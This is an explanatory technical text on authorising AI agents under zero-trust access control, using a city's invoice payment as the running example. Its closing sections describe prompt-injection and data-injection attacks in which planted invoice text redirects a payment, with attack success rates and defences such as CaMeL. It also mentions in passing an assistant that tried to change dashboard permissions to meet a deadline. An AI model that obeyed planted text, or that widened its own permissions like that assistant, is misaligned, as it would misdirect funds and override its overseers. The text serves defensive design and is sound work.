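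Defenders of identity reply that an institution has to know who can do what. If the officer leaves, an administrator can close her account, and every later lookup will fail. But there may be no list of the macaroons that agents have passed on in her name, and some may still work. An auditor asking who read invoice 1187 will want the name of an agent and a person, not proof that the reader had a valid macaroon.

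Supporters of capabilities point out that short lifetimes limit how long leftover capabilities work, that a chain can include signed names for the audit record, and that tying each capability to a key stops a thief from using a copy. But the names and keys reintroduce identity, and the service must still check a current source to learn whether the officer has left.

The two approaches are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. Reece requires services to check both the authority the agent received and the rights of the person it works for, and to allow an action only when both permit it. In the city's case, the checking agent would get a token for one invoice, and the ledger would confirm that the officer may still read that invoice. Neither check helps if the agent also holds the officer's own password or login session, which Reece points out would let it bypass the delegation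 entirely.

### Chains that cross organisations

Suppose the procurement service's agent must ask a haulage company's agent for the delivery note for invoice 1187. The haulier has no agreement with the city, but it needs to know whether the request comes from a city officer and whether each agent along the way stayed within its limits. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets the haulier check both on its own.

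Reece wants the haulier to decide on each request using only the token and information it has already stored. Asking the city's server every time would add delay, make the haulier's work depend on that server being available, and show the city when and where its agents used their authority.

The haulier first needs the city's public key, which the city can publish at a known address. It also has to know that the key belongs to the city, which publication alone can't establish. Someone has to confirm this the first time, perhaps by checking an official register or telephoning the finance department. After that, the city can sign each new key with the previous one, so the haulier doesn't have to repeat the check.

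Offline checking makes it harder to withdraw a grant quickly. If the haulier downloads the city's revocation list every ten minutes, a cancelled grant may keep working for up to ten minutes. Reece would have the haulier refuse requests when its list is older than an agreed limit. A strict limit reduces misuse, but an outage at the city can then stop legitimate deliveries. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, note that even continuous checking leaves a gap, because someone may revoke a grant while an agent is using it. They want institutions to decide beforehand whether an action already in progress may finish.

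Bucci and Lu also warn that conditions on a permission can be lost when it passes from one organisation to another. For example, the city may allow its data to be used only to check a delivery. If the procurement service's token has no field for purpose, the haulier will receive a valid permission without that condition.

Reece sets stricter rules for actions that need a person's approval when they happen. Later agents may tighten this requirement but never remove it. The approval must cover the exact action, including its arguments and target, and must work only once. A service that doesn't recognise the requirement must refuse the action. The approval is reliable only if the person saw what the agent actually submits, so if the agent shows the officer one payment and submits another, the evidence has to reveal the difference.

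Biscuit-style tokens nearly meet Reece's requirements for narrowing authority and for offline checks. They don't supply the common vocabulary, the revocation lists or the first connection between a key and an organisation. These probably need agreements between institutions more than new cryptography.

### Competing IETF proposals

Proposals involving transaction tokens are multiplying quickly. The tokens are valid only inside one trust domain, and the transaction token draft recommends OAuth identity chaining for crossing into another. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (O'Dell, 2026) describes how to do this by exchanging the transaction token for a grant that the other domain's server can accept. *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2026) proposes carrying the user's identity, the workloads' identities and the authorization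 context across several domains. McGuinness proposes a common structure for naming actors in transaction tokens, access tokens and the grants used between domains, while Prasad and colleagues focus on proving the order of the actors.

At an OAuth working group meeting on 1 June, George Fletcher, a co-author of the transaction tokens draft, reported that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared in six months. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that he used the language model Claude to find and assess them, so the count is approximate. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, while others covered agent identity, discovery, audit and related subjects. Several groups were using the name AIP for different protocols. Fletcher said there was too much for one person to read, and asked how many of the designs were deployed and how many were AI-generated.

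Participants disagreed about whether to extend OAuth or replace it. Dick Hardt argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. He reported three deployments of his alternative, AAuth, with four more on the way. Pieter Kasselman distinguished short-term improvements to existing OAuth systems from a larger overhaul that could take nearly a decade. Fletcher wanted a better way to represent delegation than the subject and actor fields, but wanted it layered so that simple cases stay simple.

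The group's chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, gave priority to documents the group had already adopted and asked for evidence that people intended to deploy the rest. That favours transaction tokens over the newer drafts. An institution building now can use token exchange between its agents and try transaction tokens behind its own gateway, where it controls every service that has to process them. It has less reason to commit to a cross-organisation format until its partners have chosen the same one.

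## Checking every action under zero-trust access control

The checking agent has confirmed that invoice 1187 matches the purchase order, and the payables agent is ready to ask the ledger to prepare the €4,200 payment. The payables agent's token shows what the authorization server allowed a few minutes ago. Since then, someone may have changed the supplier's bank details, or the officer may have cancelled the task. Under zero trust, the city checks the payment against current information before the ledger prepares it.

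### The seven tenets

Older corporate networks relied on a perimeter firewall to keep outsiders away, and anyone signed in on the inside could reach many systems. An intruder who got through the firewall could then move easily from one system to the next. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in August 2020, starts from the assumption that an attacker is already inside, so a request from the city's own server room is trusted no more than one from a café.

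NIST compares the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then treated as trusted. Such an area is an "implicit trust zone", and it should be as small as possible because the checkpoint can't enforce rules beyond it.

The approach has seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
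2. Systems secure all communication, wherever on the network it comes from.
3. A requester gets access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It considers the requester's identity, the application and the state of the device, and may also consider behaviour and surroundings.
5. The institution monitors the condition of its devices and software, and trusts none of them inherently.
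6. Systems authenticate and authorize before they allow access, and keep reassessing the requester afterwards.
7. The institution collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and access requests, and uses it to improve its security.

NIST calls these tenets an ideal that an institution may not fully reach. The third tenet needs a stricter reading for agents, because a session can contain many actions. An officer might prepare five payments in an hour after opening the ledger, while an agent could prepare fifty in a minute, or switch from reading invoices to editing suppliers, without starting a new session. The tenet even allows the requester to have been checked "sometime recently". However, the same document defines zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, and the city should apply that definition to every ledger operation.

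### Deciding and enforcing

In a zero-trust system, the policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point passes the request on or blocks it accordingly. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which instructs the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, gives two reasons for separating decision from enforcement. The enforcement point can reject malformed requests before they reach the decision point, which gives an attacker fewer ways to interfere with the decision point. Separate records of decisions and enforcement also let an investigator find an action that bypassed the decision.

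The location of the enforcement point determines how precise the rules can be. An enforcement point directly in front of the ledger can examine each payment. If the city instead puts one gateway in front of all the finance department's systems, an agent that gets through may be able to reach several of them. Some older systems can't work with a gateway of their own, so the city may have to accept a shared one for them.

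The components also need a network that ordinary programs can't reach. NIST calls this the control plane and keeps it separate from the data plane, where agents and services exchange their work. An agent that could write to the control plane could change the rules it works under. NIST also warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick an agent that helps run the security system into giving him more access. It added that institutions may let software sign in with an API key where a human administrator would need a second factor.

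If a central policy engine becomes unreachable, every process that depends on it can stop. The city can run copies in several places, but it still has to choose what happens when none of them is reachable. Bucci and colleagues recommend refusing the action by default. They allow exceptions where refusal would do more harm, such as emergency access, but want the institution to design and justify each one beforehand.

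### What identity contributes

Identity is only one of the inputs to a decision:

| Input | Where it comes from | Example for invoice 1187 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and person | Certificate and token | The payables agent, for the finance officer |
| Action and amount | The signed request | Prepare €4,200 for supplier S-302 |
| Limits | Policy records | €5,000 for the agent, €10,000 for the officer |
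| State of the host | Device monitoring | Current security updates, approved software |
| Sensitivity of the resource | The ledger's owner | Preparing payments needs stricter checks than reading invoices |
| Facts about the payee | Supplier records | Bank details unchanged for 90 days |
| Recent behaviour | Activity logs | Three payments prepared in the past hour |
| Current threats | Security feeds | No reported attack on this software |

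The certificate and token supply the first row. They also determine which limits and history are looked up, so a mistaken identity can make several other inputs wrong. Even correct identification can't establish whether the host has a known vulnerability or whether the supplier's bank account changed yesterday.

NIST describes two ways to combine the inputs. A criteria-based system allows a request only if it meets every condition. A score-based system adds up the weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A score-based system adapts more easily, but a good result on one input can compensate for a bad one on another. For a payment, the city should treat the amount and the payee as strict conditions. It could use a score to choose which permitted payments to review more closely.

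A system can also judge each request alone or consider what the same requester did earlier. NIST prefers that systems consider this history where possible, and gives the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. If she suddenly opens more than 100, the system may send an alert, although she has permission to open each one.

Comparing current actions with past behavior works less well for agents. A payables agent may legitimately handle five invoices on Monday and 300 at the end of the month, and working at 3 a.m. is not a sign of trouble. The city will probably get better results by comparing the agent's actions with its current task. An agent asked to pay one invoice has little reason to open 300 supplier files, even if it opened that many last month.

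### The request for invoice 1187

The payment request passes through the components as follows:

1. The payables agent sends a signed request to prepare €4,200 for supplier S-302, along with its access token.
2. The enforcement point in front of the ledger checks the signature, the token's audience and its expiry time. It rejects the request if any check fails.
3. It sends the relevant facts to the decision point, including the agent, the officer, the action, the amount and the grant for this task.
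4. The decision point looks up the officer's limit, the supplier's record, the state of the agent's host and the agent's recent payments.
5. It evaluates the city's policy, logs the result and returns "allow" or "deny".
6. If the answer is "allow", the enforcement point passes the request to the ledger, which prepares the payment and marks the grant as used.
7. The officer signs in to the ledger and approves the prepared payment.

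The policy for the fifth step could look like this in Rego, the policy language mentioned earlier:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.agent == "spiffe://city.example/finance/payables-agent"
  input.action == "payments.prepare"
  input.amount <= 5000
  input.amount <= data.users[input.user].payment_limit
  input.amount == data.grants[input.grant].amount
  input.supplier == data.grants[input.grant].supplier
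  data.grants[input.grant].used == false
  data.suppliers[input.supplier].days_since_bank_change >= 7
  data.hosts[input.host].compliant == true
  data.agents[input.agent].payments_last_hour < 20
}
```

`input` refers to facts from the enforcement point, and `data` refers to the city's own records. Every line in the block must be true. If a record is missing, such as the date of the supplier's last bank change, the line that uses it fails and the answer stays at the default, "deny".

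A payment of €4,900 would meet both limits but fail the fifth condition, because the officer's grant is for €4,200. A second attempt at the €4,200 payment would fail the seventh, because the grant would already be marked as used. But two copies of the request that arrive together could both pass before the ledger marks the grant. To prevent this, the ledger should recheck the grant and mark it as used in a single database transaction when it prepares the payment.

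Administrators rarely get such rules right on the first try. NIST expects an initial tuning period in which the system refuses some legitimate requests. For instance, the limit of 20 payments an hour would stop the agent on the last day of the month unless someone had planned for the extra payments.

### How a valid token becomes wrong

Programmers call the underlying problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, but the condition changes before the program acts on the result. Bucci and colleagues apply the idea to delegated authority, which may no longer exist when an agent acts, even if it was checked at issuance.

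They list five ways in which delegated authority can fail without a break-in. The institution may grant too much authority, keep no adequate record linking the grant to the action, or check authority only when a session begins. It may also treat proof of identity as proof of continuing authority, or allow an action that follows the rules but contradicts what the person wanted. All five get worse over time, because the person's circumstances and wishes drift further from the original grant.

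One of their examples is "ghost execution". Suppose the officer pays invoice 1187 by hand while her agent is still working. The agent's task no longer has a purpose, but its token remains valid, and a policy that checks only the token will let the agent pay the invoice again. The condition on used grants wouldn't help unless the ledger also marked the agent's grant as used when the officer paid. The city therefore needs a record of the task's status, separate from the token's expiry time.

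Bucci and colleagues also want decisions to consider whether the person who delegated authority can still redirect or cancel the delegation. They call this "subject agency state" and say that no current standard specifies it. An administrator can revoke the officer's grants when she leaves the city, but if she falls ill and can't be reached, there may be no definite event to prompt revocation, and her agent will keep working. The idea is sensible but hard to implement, because a service can't easily distinguish an incapacitated officer from one in a long meeting, and constantly checking her availability would be intrusive. For most tasks, an expiry date on the task itself seems more practical.

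### Expiry, introspection and shared signals

Short token lifetimes are the simplest protection against outdated decisions. When a token expires, the agent has to ask for another, and the authorization server can apply the current policy. Shorter lifetimes also mean more work for the server. A thousand agents make about 100 renewal requests a minute with ten-minute tokens and about 1,000 with one-minute tokens.

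Token introspection, the ledger's call to the authorization server described earlier, stops a cancelled token almost immediately if the ledger makes the call on every request. The ledger can save time by storing the answer for, say, 30 seconds, but a cancelled token may then work for up to 30 seconds longer. Introspection is also narrower than a policy decision, because the server may confirm that the token is active without checking whether the supplier's bank details have changed.

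With shared security signals, the ledger doesn't have to ask. A system that detects a problem sends a signed message to the services that have subscribed to its warnings. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define a common set of such messages, usually known as CAEP. They include notices that a session has ended, a credential has changed, a device no longer meets requirements, or a risk level has moved between low, medium and high. A message that cancels the payables agent's session could look like this:

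```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.city.example",
  "jti": "e81c07",
  "iat": 1794819842,
  "aud": "https://ledger.city.example",
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "payables-session-5521" },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1794819840
    }
  }
}
```

The `event_timestamp` field shows when the session was revoked, and `iat` shows when the server issued the message. Neither field shows when the compromise began, so an investigator who reads only these messages could underestimate how long an attacker had access.

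The ledger has to select a response. Kasselman and colleagues recommend ending sessions, discarding stored tokens, reducing privileges or re-evaluating the policy. They prohibit using a stored decision after a notice has withdrawn it. CAEP's messages can describe "robotic users" as well as human ones, but none of its event types is specific to language models. A system that detects a prompt injection would probably have to report it as a change in risk level.

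CAEP is now a finished standard, approved together with the framework that delivers its messages, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. Support may still vary between products, because the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes uses for three event types (ended sessions, changed credentials and device compliance) and doesn't require a product to support all of them. Before relying on risk levels, the city should confirm that both its identity provider and its ledger can handle them.

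### How long the exposure lasts

After a bad event, such as the takeover of the agent's host, the token remains usable until it expires or the ledger acts on a signal, whichever comes first:

`exposure = min(remaining token life, detection time + delivery time)`

Suppose a token lasts 10 minutes and an attacker takes over the agent at minute 3. Without a signal, the attacker can use the token for the remaining 7 minutes. If the city detects the takeover after 60 seconds and the signal takes another 20 seconds to reach the ledger, the attacker can use the token for 80 seconds.

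| Protection | Exposure in this example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 7 minutes | The server refuses to renew the token |
| Introspection on every request | About 60 seconds | The server is reachable and marks the token inactive on detection |
| Security signal | 80 seconds | The ledger receives the signal and acts on it at once |

The formula assumes that the authorization server refuses to renew the token after the bad event, which it can do only if someone detects the event before the next renewal. If detection takes 25 minutes, the server renews the token at minutes 10 and 20, the city detects the takeover at minute 28, and the last token expires at minute 30. Because detection is so slow, sending a signal shortens the exposure only from 27 minutes to 25 minutes and 20 seconds.

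An agent can send many requests in 80 seconds, so even a short exposure can be expensive. The city's limit of 20 payments an hour is therefore useful even with fast signals. With payments of €5,000 each, the agent could prepare at most €100,000 in an hour, and the officer would still have to approve them.

No arrangement removes the delay entirely, because a cancellation can still arrive just after a request. Bucci and colleagues ask services to check the current state before acting rather than rely on an earlier answer.

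### Asking a person during the task

Some actions need a person's approval when they happen. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets an agent request it through the authorization server:

1. The agent authenticates to the authorization server, names the officer and describes the permission it needs.
2. The server sends a notification to an app on the officer's phone.
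3. The officer confirms her identity in the app and approves or refuses the request.
4. If she approves, the server issues a token to the agent.

The officer's answer doesn't pass through the agent, which is the main difference from a dialog box in the agent's own window. The agent's software draws that box, chooses the text and reports which button she pressed. A compromised agent could show her a €42 payment while preparing one for €4,200, or report a click that never happened. The ledger would have no independent evidence of what she approved.

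Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that confirmation in an agent's interface isn't authorization by itself. The agent may ask the officer to confirm there, but it must then obtain a grant from the authorization server before it accesses the protected resource. The last step for invoice 1187 is sound for a similar reason. The officer signs in to the ledger and approves the ledger's own record of the payment, so the agent doesn't affect what she sees.

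CIBA works better at the start of a task than in the middle, because only the client, here the agent, can begin the exchange. Suppose the ledger detects during the payment that the supplier's bank details are new and requires the officer to confirm them. The ledger can't use CIBA to contact her, so it has to refuse the request and rely on the agent to ask for approval and try again. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that this may need further design work.

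A more basic objection is that people can't keep up with agents, and too many prompts train them to click "allow". If an agent makes 400 calls a day and the officer needs 15 seconds to read each one properly, she'll spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on approvals. Bucci and colleagues consider it rational for her to grant broad permission instead, and recommend matching the checks to the consequences of each action. The payables agent could read invoices without asking, prepare routine payments under a standing policy, and ask the officer only about new payees or large amounts.

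An agent can get around a threshold by dividing one large payment into several small ones. If the city wants the officer to confirm any payment above €3,000, it should also count the total paid to each supplier over several days. The system should also treat silence as a refusal, so that an agent can't get a payment approved by asking while she is asleep.

The objection is convincing against requiring approval for every action, but less so against requiring it for a few important ones. Even then, the officer should get few enough requests to read each one, and the city could check this by measuring how quickly she answers.

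### Security state along a chain of agents

Checking only the caller can miss a compromised agent elsewhere in the chain. Suppose an attacker takes over the payables agent just after it asks the checking agent to read invoice 1187. The checking agent's certificate and token are still valid, and its host has not changed.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish the most that an agent may ever do under a delegation from what it may do at this moment:

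`E(t) ⊆ D`

D is the authority the agent received, and E(t) is the part it can use at time t. When a monitoring system reports a problem with one agent, the decision point can reduce E(t) for agents that depend on that agent. The decision point can never expand E(t) beyond D.

A warning about one agent can limit what the other is allowed to do. If someone compromises the payables agent, the policy can restrict the checking agent's work for it. If the checking agent reads an invoice with planted instructions, the policy can suspend the payables agent's payment for that invoice but let it pay others. Khan and Syed also describe a "jail" mode, in which an agent works in an isolated environment with fewer permissions. The policy could let the checking agent finish reading the invoice there but prevent it from sending anything out. If any required security information is missing or out of date,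 the system refuses the request.

Khan and Syed support the design with five stated security properties and worked examples of decisions. These can show that the rules are consistent, but not how often they would interrupt legitimate work in a running system. Khan and Syed also assume that another system detects the problem, that the record of delegations is accurate, and that every protected operation goes through an enforcement point. A false alarm could halt several agents, and an attacker who learned to trigger alarms could delay payments.

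The design also couldn't rely on an ordinary exchanged token for the delegation history, because the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues doesn't let a service base its decision on earlier actors in the chain. The city would have to give the decision point a separate, trustworthy record of who delegated to whom. Khan and Syed concede that a general policy engine could use the same information if it had it. Their contribution is mainly a set of rules for deciding which agents a warning should affect.

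### Preparing the decision in advance

Checking every action can also be slow. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a report from the company Ond Holdings, tries to shorten the last step by doing most of the work earlier. An approval service reviews one exact action and signs a short-lived pass for it. When the action is due, a trusted component called an adapter reconstructs the outgoing request, and a local gate compares it with the pass. In one database transaction, the gate then marks the pass as used, updates any spending limit and writes a receipt. Changing the payee or the amount would require a new pass.

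Wang tested the design with 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. In one mode, the system requested approval only when a worker was ready to perform the write. In the other, it had prepared the approval beforehand. The final check was faster with prepared approval, but the complete process took longer:

| Maximum simultaneous workers | Final check, approval on demand | Final check, prepared approval | Complete process, approval on demand | Complete process, prepared approval |
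|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

The times for the final check are 95th percentiles, so at least 95% of checks took no longer. The times for the complete process are averages, and for prepared approval they include the time each pass spent waiting for the rest of its batch. Prepared approval therefore helps only when a task has to wait anyway. For example, if the city sends all its payments at 5 p.m., the approval service can review invoice 1187 earlier in the afternoon. The service can't prepare approval for an action that an agent chooses only a moment before performing it.

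All the writes completed, and the stored data matched the approved data. But Wang ran the test on file storage that he operated himself, so it provides little evidence about payments or attacks by outsiders. He also acknowledges three limits of the gate. If two regions keep separate databases of used passes, each can accept a copy of the same pass. A pass and the gate's stored policy can agree while both are out of date. And the receipt shows only that the gate released a request, so it can't confirm that the outside service carried it out.

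### Proving that a request satisfies the policy

The decision point normally sees all the facts it uses, which can be a problem across organisations. An outside bank might want proof that the officer may authorise €4,200, while the city may not want to reveal her exact limit. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, use such proofs for individual requests. Their proof has to establish four things together:

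`authorized = right agent ∧ right request ∧ right context ∧ policy satisfied`

The symbol ∧ means "and". The bank would see an identifier for the agent, hashes of the request and its context, the version of the policy, a unique number and a time. The officer's limit would stay private. Each condition prevents a different misuse. The first stops another agent from reusing the proof, and the second stops the agent from getting a proof for one payment and using it for another.

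The prototype implements only part of this. It doesn't yet include the context, so it can't prove, for example, that the agent's host was in good condition. The most important gap is that the proof covers only the request the agent presented, not the action a system performs after verification. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández identify this as an open problem.

The four conditions also don't include a signature from anyone who vouches for the private facts, so the bank would need some other assurance that the agent didn't invent the officer's €10,000 limit. Inside the city, where the decision point can look up the limit directly, the proof would add complexity for little benefit.

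### What the audit record must contain

After a disputed payment, an investigator has to connect what the officer wanted with what the agent did. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an early IETF draft, proposes four kinds of record. Interaction records contain the person's instructions and approvals, and action records contain calls to services. Delegation records show who passed authority to whom. Authorization transition records show each change in permission, so an investigator can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. A shared trace number links all four.

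The ledger should write its own action record from the request it received, since a compromised agent could misreport its actions. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also suggest sending important records to an append-only log, where nobody can alter or delete them unnoticed. This doesn't help if the ledger doesn't record an action, or if everyone who keeps records colludes. The records also need protection, because prompts and payment details can contain personal information. The log can store a hash of a conversation while the city keeps the text elsewhere, under stricter access rules.

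Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for the contents. Audit events must identify the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the requested action and the decision. They must also include the time, a number that links related events, any security information that influenced the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. For invoice 1187, the record could look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-7731",
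  "trace_id": "task-5521",
  "parent_id": "instruction-0912",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-16T09:01:12Z",
  "agent": "spiffe://city.example/finance/payables-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "finance-officer-27",
  "resource": "https://ledger.city.example",
  "action": {
    "operation": "payments.prepare",
    "invoice": "1187",
    "supplier": "S-302",
    "amount": "4200.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "request_hash": "9c41...",
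  "grant": "grant-5521",
  "token_id": "tok-88f2",
  "decision": "allow",
  "policy_version": "payments-41",
  "host_state": "compliant",
  "outcome": "prepared"
}
```

The `agent` and `on_behalf_of` fields identify the program and the person separately, and `parent_id` leads back to the officer's instruction. The record contains the token's identifier instead of the token itself, because a thief could copy the token from the log. The city also needs the policy version, although it isn't on the minimum list. Without it, if an administrator lowers the agent's limit to €3,000 next month, an auditor could compare the payment with the new policy and wrongly conclude that the ledger should have refused it.

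The request and the decision also have to be inseparable. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed an authorization and the request for an action as separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid authorization, and both signatures still passed. The developers fixed this by covering both with one signature. The city's decision point can do the same by signing the hash of the exact request together with its answer, the grant and the policy version.

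## When a correctly identified agent does the wrong thing

Suppose someone breaks into the supplier's mailbox and, before invoice 1187 reaches the city, adds a sentence saying to pay a different account. The payables agent's model reads the invoice, treats the sentence as an instruction and sends the ledger a request to prepare the altered payment. The agent's certificate is genuine, its token is current, its signature matches the request, and nobody has stolen a key. The ledger can therefore stop the payment only if the request breaks a limit on what the agent may do.

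### Hardy's compiler

Programs misused valid permissions long before language models existed. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could give Tymshare's compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so the engineers let it write to any file there. That directory contained the company's billing records. When a customer entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output.

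Hardy argues the code that wrote the output was correct. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of forbidden names would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. The trouble was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission for the directory, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

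Hardy's remedy is a capability of the kind described earlier. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to pass.

The payables agent is in a similar position. Whoever altered the invoice has no permissions at the ledger but can influence how the agent uses its own. Giving Tymshare's compiler the right capabilities would have fixed its problem, because it did exactly what its code specified. But an agent's model chooses among its capabilities after reading the invoice, and planted text can influence that choice. Capabilities therefore protect the city only if the agent holds none that would be useful to the attacker.

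### Which grants stop the payment

The city could give the agent a standing grant for routine payments or a separate grant for each payment:

| Payment the agent requests | Grant for any approved supplier, up to €5,000 | Grant for €4,200 to S-302 for invoice 1187 |
|---|---|---|
| €4,200 to an account the city has never used | Blocked | Blocked |
| €4,200 to S-417, another approved supplier | Allowed | Blocked |
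| €4,900 to S-302 | Allowed | Blocked |
| €4,200 to S-302 for goods that never arrived | Allowed | Allowed |

The standing grant stops an attacker who wants the money sent to an unknown account. It fails if the attacker controls supplier S-417, which might be a small company that the city approved last year. The officer still has to approve the prepared payment, but in the ledger she will see a supplier the city knows and the amount she expected.

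The narrow grant is only as reliable as the source of its details. The officer said "pay invoice 1187" and didn't name a payee. If the authorization server copies the supplier and amount from the invoice file, the attacker in effect chooses whom the agent can pay and how much. The server should take both from the purchase order and the supplier register, which the sender of an invoice can't edit.

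### What authentication leaves open

Authentication identifies the program calling the ledger, but it provides no evidence that the call serves the officer's task. Otsuka and colleagues call the missing check "semantic intent verification" and list it first among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

Let P be the set of actions that the city's policy permits, and W the set of actions that serve the officer's purpose. The failure occurs in the part of P that lies outside W:

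`permitted but wrong = P \ W`

A stronger signature changes neither P nor W. A narrower grant removes the payment to S-417 from P, but the authorization server can apply only the parts of W that someone has written down.

An agent can also take a permitted but wrong action without an attacker's involvement. If two suppliers have each sent an invoice numbered 1187, the model may pick the wrong one. It may also read "4.200", the usual way to write four thousand two hundred in much of Europe, as four euros and twenty cents. There was also no attacker involved when the assistant described earlier tried to change a dashboard's permissions because a deadline was near.

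Even strong models fail some ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with no prompt injections. GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of them and GPT-4.1 completed 75.3%. These figures don't show how often the agents did damage, since an agent can also fail by stopping or refusing.

A misreading and an attack can leave identical entries in the ledger's log. A filter that searches invoices for planted instructions can't catch a misreading, because the invoice contains none. The grant for €4,200 to S-302 blocks a payment to S-417 in both cases, because the ledger checks the request against the grant regardless of what caused the error. Limits are probably more reliable against mistakes than against attacks, because an attacker can search for a harmful request that satisfies every limit.

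### How often prompt injection succeeds

In January 2025, NIST published tests of agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that redirects an agent. Since then, companies have replaced their models and attackers have improved their methods.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote text for places an outsider could control, such as an email or a code repository comment. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. The second condition is realistic because an officer is more likely to read the agent's summary than its log of calls.

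The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack worked against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. Attacks on agents that called tools, as the payables agent does, succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

The percentages are hard to apply to a working system. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. But a real attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 invoices would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones can be more resistant.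 When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested some later models with a fixed set of attacks on multi-agent systems. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none of the 949 cases against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the set more than immunity to injection.

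Fixed attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds, knowing only how often each version worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the success rate rose from zero to 4.6%.

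Vague requests make injection easier. Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how much the user left outside text to determine. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the action itself open, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups with more specific requests. The officer's request falls between the extremes because "pay invoice 1187" specifies the action but leaves the agent to find the payee and amount.

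Planted text can mislead an agent with false data, without containing an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested false data that a model mistakes for trusted information, such as the name of a message's author. False data succeeded in up to 50% of cases against defences that held planted instructions to a success rate of 0.7% or less. In the city's case, the invoice could contain a fake note from the finance director approving a new account. If the agent believed the note, it would still be trying to pay invoice 1187, so a defence that looks for a change of task may find nothing unusual.

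### CaMeL

Since a model can't reliably recognise hostile text, some researchers limit what the text can affect. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two language models. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads the outside data but can't call tools. For invoice 1187, the program might be:

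```python
invoice = read_invoice_file("1187")
amount = quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)
supplier = read_purchase_order("1187").supplier
prepare_payment(supplier, amount)
```

An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program. The planted sentence reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a fifth line that pays someone else. It can still change the value of `amount`, because the quarantined model takes that value from the invoice. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the interpreter therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. The city could add a policy that a payment's amount must come from the purchase order. The interpreter would then refuse to run the last line of this program, and the planning model would have to write a program that follows the policy.

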